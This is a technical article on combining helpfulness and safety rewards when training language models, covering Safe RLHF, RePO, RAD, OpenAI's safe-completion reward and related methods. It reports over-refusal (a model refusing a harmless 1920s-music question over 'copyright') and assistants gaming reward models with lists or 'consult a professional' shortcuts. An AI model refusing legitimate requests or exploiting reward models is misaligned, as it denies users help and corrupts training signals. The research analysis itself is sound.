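If the model exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers the whole expression without bound. If the model stays below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the expression is lowest when $\lambda$ is zero, which leaves only helpfulness. The best model is therefore the most helpful one that stays within the limit.

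For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\tau$ is the same for every response, so training simply maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) = r_h(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)$$

This is a weighted sum again, with $\lambda$ as the weight on safety. Safe RLHF alternates between updating the assistant with PPO at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ itself:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k - \tau)$$

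$\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier reacts. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a more common version, which changes $\lambda$ itself in proportion to the violation and resets it to zero if it turns negative. The paper also gives each constrained objective its own multiplier, so a developer could set separate limits for fraud and self-harm.

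Dai and colleagues also divide the combined update by $1+\lambda$, so increasing $\lambda$ shifts the balance towards safety without making the updates larger. At $\lambda = 1$ the two objectives count equally, and at $\lambda = 3$ safety has three quarters of the weight.

Suppose the limit is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The table uses invented average costs for six updates to show how the changing multiplier affects two responses to the same prompt. The risky response scores 6 for helpfulness and has a cost of 2, while the cautious response scores 2 and has a cost of −1.

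| Update | Average cost | Multiplier | Reward, risky answer | Reward, cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.49 | 3.02 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 4.01 |
| 4 | −1 | 2.46 | 1.08 | 4.46 |
| 5 | −2 | 1.92 | 2.16 | 3.92 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.31 | 3.38 | 3.31 |

The risky answer scores higher at first. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, and by the second update the cautious answer scores higher. Once the average drops below the limit, the multiplier falls, and by the sixth update the risky answer scores slightly higher again. Training would then make risky answers more common, so the cost could rise above the limit again and restart the cycle. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces these swings but also corrects violations more slowly.

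### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that answered about half of their evaluation prompts harmfully. Each round included new preference labels, new reward and cost models, and another run of reinforcement learning. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Under their cost model, a cost of −3 corresponds to a 95% probability that a response is safe.

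Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model from the third round, Beaver-v3. The researchers also had judges compare pairs of models, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players:

| Judge | Beaver-v3's gain in helpfulness | Beaver-v3's gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |

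A lead of 364 points means an expected win rate of about 89%, and a lead of 238 means about 80%. Both gains are large, but they come from the whole process, including the fresh labels and the prompts researchers wrote to attack the latest model, so they don't show what the changing multiplier contributed.

The Safe RLHF researchers also trained assistants on $r_h - \nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared the assistants' responses with Alpaca's. At weights of 0.5 and below, the assistants gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and at 5 and above they gained harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, still improved more.

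In theory, a changing weight has no advantage over the best fixed one. With a KL penalty and a sufficiently flexible model, the best model under the limit is also the best model for one fixed weight, which is the value where $\lambda$ would settle. Safe RLHF may have done better because that value lay between the weights tested, perhaps between 2 and 5, or because changing the weight during training helped PPO. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Finding a good weight in one run takes less compute than trying seven weights in separate runs, though the developer still has to choose the limit.

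### Little evidence about refusals

Dai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was "willing to respond", but they didn't report an over-refusal rate. Their evaluation prompts came from harm categories, public datasets and their own attacks. On many of these prompts, a higher helpfulness rating could just mean that the assistant explained its refusals better.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that the models from the second and third rounds often refused even ordinary questions. When asked for some cool music from the 1920s, Beaver-v2 declined because of "copyright restrictions", while Beaver-v3 suggested jazz, blues and ragtime. The paper gives examples but no refusal rate.

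*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a human assessment of Safe RLHF's answers to XSTest. It lists 221 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts under "correct non-refusal", which would imply an over-refusal rate of about 12%. But the same column includes counts from cost models that can only label a response as safe or unsafe. The human assessors may therefore also have been judging safety rather than refusal, in which case they would have counted a refusal of a harmless request as correct.

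This reward will probably cause over-refusal because it favors lower costs even when every response is already safe. Suppose a bread recipe scores 5 for helpfulness and has a cost of −2, while a refusal scores 0 and has a cost of −8. With a multiplier of 1, the reward is 7 for the recipe and 8 for the refusal. Over-refusal is more likely with a cost limit of −3 than with a limit of 0, because the multiplier keeps rising until the average cost is well inside the safe range.

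### How safe answers offset harmful ones

A limit on the average cost also allows harmful answers to some prompts if the answers to others are safe enough. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, an assistant gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the assistant meets a limit of 0 even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

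Very safe answers lower the average cost, which lowers the multiplier, so harmful answers to other prompts lose less reward. This trade across prompts differs from compensation within one response, where helpfulness makes up for harm.

The strictness of the limit therefore depends on the mix of training prompts. Suppose responses to harmless prompts have an average cost of −3 and the limit is 0. If half the prompts are harmless, responses to the rest can have an average cost of up to 3. If 80% are harmless, that rises to 12. A developer could weaken the safety constraint just by adding harmless prompts, such as recipe requests and homework questions, to the training set.

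Peng and colleagues tested this by choosing training prompts on which Alpaca already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF didn't make the model safer on these prompts. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe, compared with a few per batch under their method.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports that software agents in simulated navigation and movement tasks can stay within a safety limit on average while a small share of their runs goes far over it. Agents could reduce the worst violations and still perform well in the movement tasks, but not in the navigation tasks, because safe runs there were either too rare or achieved little. Similarly, a stricter constraint on an assistant may work only if it can already write answers that are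 both safe and useful.

### Penalising each violation

The method that Peng and colleagues propose, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with the amount by which it exceeds zero:

$$R(x,y) = r_h(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\big(C(x,y),\, 0\big)$$

In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the amounts are 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. The method grades safe responses on helpfulness alone and unsafe ones on both helpfulness and cost. The bread recipe now earns 5 and the refusal earns 0, so the method should also reduce the incentive to refuse harmless requests.

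The multiplier works differently too. After each batch it grows in proportion to the average violation, and it never falls:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\Big(\lambda_k + \alpha\,\overline{\max(C,0)},\; \lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

The bar marks an average over the batch. The researchers set $\lambda_{\max}$ to 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama 3.2 3B. Since an assistant will probably always produce a few responses with a positive cost, a long enough run should end with the multiplier at its maximum. RePO is then a sum with a fixed weight on violations, so its main advantage over Safe RLHF is the cut-off at zero, not a better way of adjusting the weight.

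In the table, the cost model and GPT-4o judged mostly different prompts. The change in helpfulness is measured in points from the helpfulness reward model.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
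| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca has an average cost 12.5 points below the limit, but the same cost model classifies more than 9% of its responses as unsafe. Low-cost responses offset the unsafe ones in the average.

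RePO did better in every column. The GPT-4o figures are stronger evidence than the cost model's, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. The gain was large on prompts about physical safety, such as a request to explain why holding soda in your mouth removes plaque. When both methods started from Alpaca, GPT-4o judged 49% of RePO's answers to these prompts safe, compared with 22% of Safe RLHF's.

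However, the compared models differ in more than the cut-off. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared their model with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama, they trained both models themselves, but they multiplied RePO's helpfulness term by 0.05 and left its cost term unchanged. They list no such rescaling for Safe RLHF, and they gave RePO a higher learning rate. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from a heavier weight on safety. They didn't measure over-refusal, so the expected benefit on harmless requests is untested.

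A cut-off also relies more heavily on the cost model's zero point. If the cost model wrongly gives a good answer about medicines a cost of 1, a multiplier of 15 takes 15 points off the answer's reward, and the multiplier won't fall later in training. Under Safe RLHF, the multiplier would fall once the average cost was below the limit, so the same error would matter less.

### Constraining the whole range of costs

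In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of the trained model's costs with that of the model before reinforcement learning. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them at matching positions, called quantiles. It trains the model to have a lower cost at every quantile, including among its worst responses. They report that RAD's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful.

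But the constraint doesn't fully enforce that aim. It adds up the improvements at quantiles where the trained model has the lower cost and requires the total to reach a minimum. Quantiles where the model has become worse count as zero. A large improvement among responses that were already safe could therefore satisfy the constraint even if the worst responses became more harmful. RAD lets developers reduce this risk by giving more weight to the upper quantiles.

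*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors to Safe RLHF, including HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model's average cost meets the limit. This guards against an unlucky sample of responses, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the average.

### Changing the rule and the cost model separately

A constraint can only be as good as the costs it acts on. Pandit and colleagues changed both the rule and the cost model in Safe RLHF, and tested each change on its own. Their rule applies a fixed penalty whenever the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit:

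$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r_h(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

This looks similar to RePO's formula, but the cut-off applies to the average instead of to each response, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because they expected a constraint on every response to make training brittle.

They set $\lambda$ to 20. Values between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts unsafe. At 30, all the responses were safe according to their cost model, but many were much less helpful. Their theorem guarantees that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least the highest possible helpfulness score divided by $\epsilon$. If helpfulness scores went up to 10, a $\lambda$ of 20 would allow an excess of 0.5, which is a weak guarantee because their costs only run from 0 to 1.

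The researchers trained the new cost model, a classifier, on about 2,500 responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. They then trained an assistant with each combination of rule and cost model, and people judged the responses. One test used the researchers' own prompts, and the other used the 200-prompt version of JailbreakBench, a public set.

| Cost model | Rule | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
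|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On the researchers' own prompts, the new rule alone raised safety by 6.3 points and the new cost model alone raised it by 11.3. Together they raised it by 29.6, far more than the sum of the separate gains. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench and in ratings by WildGuard, an outside safety classifier. WildGuard rated 53.0% of responses safe with neither change and 93.5% with both.

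The cost model mattered somewhat more than the rule in each comparison, but the size of the combined gain is more interesting. An inaccurate cost model can keep the average cost above the limit even when the responses are safe. The fixed penalty then stays on and pushes the assistant away from good answers as well as bad ones. With an accurate cost model, the penalty switches off when the responses are safe, and the assistant can become more helpful.

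A difference in scale may also explain some of the combined gain. The new cost model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, while the old one's can be much larger in either direction. Unless the researchers retuned the changing multiplier for the new cost model, it would have adjusted more slowly and penalized unsafe responses less. The third row of the table would then understate how well the new cost model can work with the old rule.

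The old cost model may also be better than the experiment suggests. On 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's own test data, Pandit and colleagues found that it marked 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe and had an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had measured accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. A gap this wide probably reflects a difference in setup, such as the input format or the threshold. If the same problem affected training, the experiment exaggerates the benefit of replacing the cost model.

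Pandit and colleagues attribute the old cost model's errors to its training loss. They argue that as the number of responses grows, comparisons increase faster than safe/unsafe labels, so a safe response that is repeatedly ranked below even safer ones can get a positive cost. In their worked example, the cost is about 0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues use counts the labels again in every comparison, so labels and comparisons increase at the same rate. With that correction, the response in the example gets a cost of −0.45 and is still classified as safe.

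RePO's results are also evidence that the cost model isn't the main problem. Peng and colleagues used one of Dai and colleagues' cost models unchanged, yet GPT-4o judged 21 to 23 percentage points more responses safe with RePO than with Safe RLHF. The runs differed in other ways too, but a better rule can probably improve safety a good deal even with the old cost model.

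## Multiplying the scores

Constrained training still subtracts a cost from a helpfulness score, so a response can make up for some harm by being more helpful. OpenAI tried a different rule for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, from August 2025, describes a reward that multiplies the two scores on safety-related prompts:

$$R(x,y) = h(x,y)\cdot s(x,y)$$

The helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ range from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if either score is zero, and it never exceeds the lower score.

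The table applies the rule to the invented scores from earlier. The last column squares the safety score to give safety extra weight in the product.

| Request | Response | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | $h \cdot s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb | Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Make a bomb | Vague instructions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Make a bomb | Explanation of the danger, with a safe alternative | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
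| Make a bomb | Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Kill a frozen process | Explanation | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Kill a frozen process | Refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The plain product puts the best answer first on both prompts. But it still ranks vague bomb instructions above a bare refusal, as the equal-weight sum did, because they score eight times as high on helpfulness and about a third as high on safety. Squaring the safety score reverses that order, but it also wrongly puts the refusal first on the frozen-process prompt. So multiplying alone doesn't determine how to balance helpfulness and safety, and the rankings depend heavily on how the two reward models assign their scores.

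### What OpenAI's two scores measure

The safety reward model checks a response against the written policy for the prompt's category, such as privacy or wrongdoing. A response scores 1 if it fully complies, 0 if the violation is severe or definite, and in between if the violation is minor and borderline. If the vague bomb instructions clearly broke the policy, they would score 0 and rank below the bare refusal.

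The helpfulness reward model measures both direct and indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well a response does the task the user asked for. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in other ways, through relevant alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. The model outputs a single score, which is high if the response does well on either.

One of OpenAI's test prompts asks for the exact design of a circuit that remotely ignites a pyrotechnic charge. The user might be preparing a firework display or building a bomb, and OpenAI calls such requests dual-use. The scores below are invented, and $h$ is the higher of the two helpfulness scores.

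| Response | Direct | Indirect | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Design with some values left out | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| General guidance, safety standards and a checklist | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bare refusal | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The safe partial answer beats full compliance because it is safe, and it beats the bare refusal because it is useful.

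Credit for indirect help also makes the reward stricter about harm, because an unsafe response has to outscore the best safe one. If the bare refusal were the only safe response, a perfectly helpful answer could outscore it with a safety score of 0.11. To outscore the general guidance, the same answer would need a safety score above 0.80.

The drawback is that, on harmless requests, training does little to encourage a full answer if advice to consult a manual scores nearly as high for indirect helpfulness as the full answer does for direct helpfulness. The helpfulness model therefore has to score alternatives much lower when a direct answer would have been safe.

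### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 gave the complete design when the firework prompt read like a technical exercise. It refused when a second prompt asked how to light the charge, although both prompts asked for the same information. Its safety training had focused on recognising bad requests, so its response depended on the wording. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, declined to give specific values for the first prompt. It referred the user to fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier.

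OpenAI changed its written policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse if a request sought, or too closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the *response* would make it materially easier to cause harm, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques.

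The request still matters because the policy calls for a polite refusal if a user says they want to blow up a building, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. Both reward models also receive the prompt and the final answer. Unlike DeepSeek-R1's safety model, neither receives the reasoning, so this reward puts no direct pressure on what the assistant writes in its reasoning.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tunes the assistant on examples. It gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant policy, records the reasoning and the answer, and uses another model to filter out unsafe answers. The training examples omit the policy from the prompt, so the assistant has to learn the rules. OpenAI had already used this method, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, where the choice was to comply or refuse. Safe completions have three response modes: a direct answer,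 high-level guidance within the policy's limits, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives.

### The controlled experiment

OpenAI trained two models with a setup like o4-mini's, one of its smaller reasoning models. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. Each model answered the same safety-related prompts four times, about 9,000 prompts in all, taken from ChatGPT traffic. An automatic grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each response as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

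The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a full point more helpful on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1, safety advice a 2 and useful alternatives a 3, because the reward had trained the model to offer safety advice and alternatives. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

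Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy provide a more independent check. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison.

| Human evaluation, controlled experiment | Safe-completion training | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Helpfulness win rate | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed helpfulness and safety together, and they rated a third fewer of its responses as clearly unsafe. The safety gain is small, but the helpfulness result suggests that people prefer an explained refusal or a partial answer to a bare refusal.

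OpenAI also had a model grade how harmful the unsafe responses were, on a four-level scale that combined the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Safe-completion training shifted unsafe responses from the moderate and high levels towards low and negligible. OpenAI found the same shift when it counted all responses, safe and unsafe, which suggests that severe failures did not become a smaller share of unsafe responses only because there were more mild ones.

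The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably minor. An explanation with alternatives gives the model more chances than a bare refusal to include something it shouldn't. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a more cautious change, making refusals more explanatory and constructive without moving the boundary between answering and refusing.

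The experiment tests the whole safe-completion method, including the new supervised examples and response modes. Much of the gain may have come from imitating good partial answers, before the model received a multiplied reward. To isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, OpenAI would have needed to give two models the same supervised training and then change only how they were combined in the reward.

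### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI ran the same tests on o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety with the automatic grader, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and GPT-5 Thinking won on helpfulness by 0.56 to 0.32.

On the biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% moderately and 3.7% highly), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses, so the drop in these more harmful answers was even bigger than the percentages suggest.

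These models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about the reward than the controlled experiment is. The larger gains might mean that a stronger model learns safe completion better, as OpenAI suggests, or that GPT-5 is better at many things.

An outside test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-5's safety. It found harmful content in 63 of 120 GPT-5 responses and 52 of 120 GPT-4o responses, Futurism reports. The group argues that safe completion prevents unsafe outputs less well than the earlier refusal system, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect improvements it had made in early October. The difference of 11 responses could be chance, and this test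 also compared whole models rather than the safety methods alone.

Still, a grader that mainly evaluates the output may miss a danger unless the user has made it explicit. In one of the group's examples, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o had refused to do. The same text could be harmless for a novelist and dangerous for somebody in distress.

OpenAI has since added tests for this kind of case. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant gains on them. GPT-6 Astra also handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while being more helpful on legitimate ones. The card's main metric, the "safe completion rate", counts responses and actions that the policies don't disallow. It measures only safety, so a high rate doesn't show whether OpenAI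 still multiplies the scores.

### The log-sigmoid rule

OpenAI's rule needs scores with a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores don't have. Bradley–Terry scores can also be negative, so multiplying a helpfulness score of −3 by a safety score of −2 would give a reward of 6. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for such scores from probabilities.

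They start with one quality and let $G = 1$ mean that a response is good. The aim is a model that writes what the starting model $\pi_0$ would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\; P(G=1 \mid x,y)$$

Raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets a developer choose how strongly to favour good responses. Training with a reward $u$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has a known best solution, which is proportional to

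$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

The two expressions match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good:

$$u(x,y) = \log P(G=1 \mid x,y)$$

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so

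$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score, or centring, removes any constant that the reward model has added to all the scores for a prompt.

For helpfulness and safety together, the response should be good in both respects. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of both is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

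$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_h - r_{h,\text{ref}}\big) + \log \sigma\big(r_s - r_{s,\text{ref}}\big)$$

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses. The first has a 0.9 probability of being good on each quality, and the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99.

| Response | Logits | Sum of logits | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 2.20 and 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
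| 0.45 and 0.99 | −0.20 and 4.60 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

Adding the logits, which amounts to adding the raw scores, gives a tie. Under the new rule with $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by 1.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor would be nearly 400.

The log-sigmoid rises almost in a straight line while a score is well below its reference, then flattens out above it. Making an already very safe answer safer therefore adds almost nothing to its transformed score. Raising a response's probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. The assistant also gains less by exploiting errors at the top of the reward model's range.

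### Experiments with the log-sigmoid rule

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 assistant with PPO, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. They compared their rule with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. They scored the results with a larger reward model that was not used in the training. A response counted as a win only if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

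The log-sigmoid rule did better than the weighted sum at every tested distance from the starting model. Far from the starting model, results with the weighted sum deteriorated as the assistant exploited the reward models. Closer to it, there was little exploitation, so the log-sigmoid rule's advantage there probably came from requiring responses to be both helpful and safe. The rule also did better when the researchers skipped reinforcement learning and picked the best of up to 191 responses.

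In runs with a single reward model, the transformation made two known shortcuts much less common. Assistants trained on the raw helpfulness score often formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

Centring and the log-sigmoid work only in combination. On the helpfulness task, centring alone changed nothing, as expected, since it only subtracts a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid alone, with the reference fixed at zero, did worse than the raw score. Zero may be far too low a reference for some prompts and too high to reach for others.

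The choice of references takes the place of weights. A low safety reference is easy to beat, so the safety term soon flattens out and training concentrates on helpfulness. For the combined PPO runs, the researchers set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 responses to each prompt in the training data. When they trained for harmlessness alone, they used a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. This is convenient, but a safety model that overrates refusals will score most answers to harmless questions below the reference.

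The results are good evidence that the rule improves on a weighted sum when the aim is to do fairly well on both scores. They are weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because the combined runs used only prompts from the helpfulness dataset and the researchers didn't measure refusal rates.

### The same ranking with different strength

With both references at zero, the log-sigmoid rule becomes the logarithm of a product:

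$$\log\sigma(r_h) + \log\sigma(r_s) = \log\big(\sigma(r_h)\,\sigma(r_s)\big)$$

If $h = \sigma(r_h)$ and $s = \sigma(r_s)$, this is $\log(h \cdot s)$. Taking the logarithm of positive numbers preserves their order, so both rules rank responses the same way, but they reward improvements by different amounts. Raising the product from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.18. The logarithm therefore concentrates training on the worst responses, while the product rewards the two improvements about equally.

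The next table uses the bomb request again. The advantages are what GRPO would compute if these four responses made up a group.

| Response | Product | Logarithm | Advantage, product | Advantage, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.05 | −3.05 | −0.88 | −1.15 |
| Vague instructions | 0.24 | −1.43 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Explanation with a safe alternative | 0.47 | −0.77 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
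| Bare refusal | 0.10 | −2.34 | −0.62 | −0.45 |

The logarithm discourages the full instructions more strongly, but it also encourages the vague ones more. GRPO's rescaling hides part of the difference between the rules. In an algorithm that doesn't rescale, a safety score of 0.0001 would lower a response's reward by 9.2 points under the logarithm and by at most 1 under the product. The larger penalty makes a severe violation stand out, but a grading error can produce the same penalty. A score of exactly zero would make the reward infinitely negative, so scores that can reach zero need a floor before the logarithm is applied.

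### When the judgements aren't independent

Multiplying probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt and response, knowing whether the response was judged helpful doesn't help predict whether it will be judged safe. This still allows helpful responses to be less safe in general. Wang and colleagues note that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because you can't tell from separate reward models how often a response would be judged both helpful and safe.

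The assumption that the two judgments are independent can fail when people imagine different users. Suppose half the judges picture a nurse asking about a drug dose and find the answer both helpful and safe, while the other half picture somebody in distress and find it neither. Each quality has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the share of judges who find the answer both helpful and safe is 0.5. If half the judges instead found it helpful but unsafe and the other half found it safe but unhelpful, that share would be zero and the product would still be 0.25.

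High probabilities limit the error from assuming independence. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.9, the chance of both must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. If they are 0.45 and 0.99, it must lie between 0.44 and 0.45. The first response in Wang and colleagues' example is therefore better however the judgements are related. The assumption matters most for scores near the middle of the range, which are common on dual-use requests.

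OpenAI's scores are less closely tied to probabilities. The safety score measures how closely a response follows the policy, so a score of 0.5 means a borderline, minor violation, not necessarily a 50% chance that the response is safe. Multiplying such scores is still a sensible way to require both helpfulness and safety, but the derivation doesn't show that it balances them correctly.

### When every response scores zero

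Suppose a jailbreak works on an assistant so reliably that every response it samples is a definite violation. All the safety scores are zero, so all the products are zero too, and an algorithm that compares the responses gets no training signal from them. These are the prompts where the assistant most needs correction. If 2% of its responses to a prompt would earn a reward above zero, a group of eight has an 85% chance of containing none of them, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance.

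Giving unsafe responses a small positive safety score can lead training to favor the more helpful ones. If two dangerous answers both get 0.01 for safety, and 0.9 and 0.3 for helpfulness, their products are 0.009 and 0.003. GRPO rescales this small difference to advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, so training would reinforce the more helpful dangerous answer. The safety scores have to reflect how severe each violation is, as the rankings used to train Safe RLHF's cost model do.

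The log-sigmoid rule keeps some signal here, because a sigmoid never quite reaches zero and its logarithm keeps falling as a response gets more dangerous. Extra helpfulness can offset only a limited amount of this drop, because the helpfulness term flattens out above its reference. But if both scores are far below their references, the rule behaves like a plain sum.

OpenAI's supervised stage probably reduces the problem before reinforcement learning begins. An assistant that has already learned to write safe partial answers is more likely to include at least one in each group, and that answer then gets a clearly higher product than the others.

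## Capping the reward of unsafe answers and refusals

A developer can also cap the reward of unsafe responses so that helpfulness can't make up for harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, uses one cap for unsafe responses and another for refusals.

Qwen3Guard is a guard model that labels a response "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and marks whether it is a refusal. The Qwen3Guard team used the 4-billion-parameter version to train a small assistant, Qwen3-4B, with two different rewards.

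The safety-only reward is 1 if the guard labels both the assistant's reasoning and its final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $r_h$ from a separate reward model called WorldPM:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\; r_h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\; r_h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ r_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

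For unsafe responses, the top line takes the lower of −10 and the helpfulness score, so responses with helpfulness scores of 6 and 0 both get −10. The middle line does the same for refusals, with a cap of −5. Every other response keeps its helpfulness score, so the rule gives no extra credit for being especially safe.

Here are both rewards for the bomb request, with invented helpfulness scores:

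| Response | Helpfulness score | Guard's verdict | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
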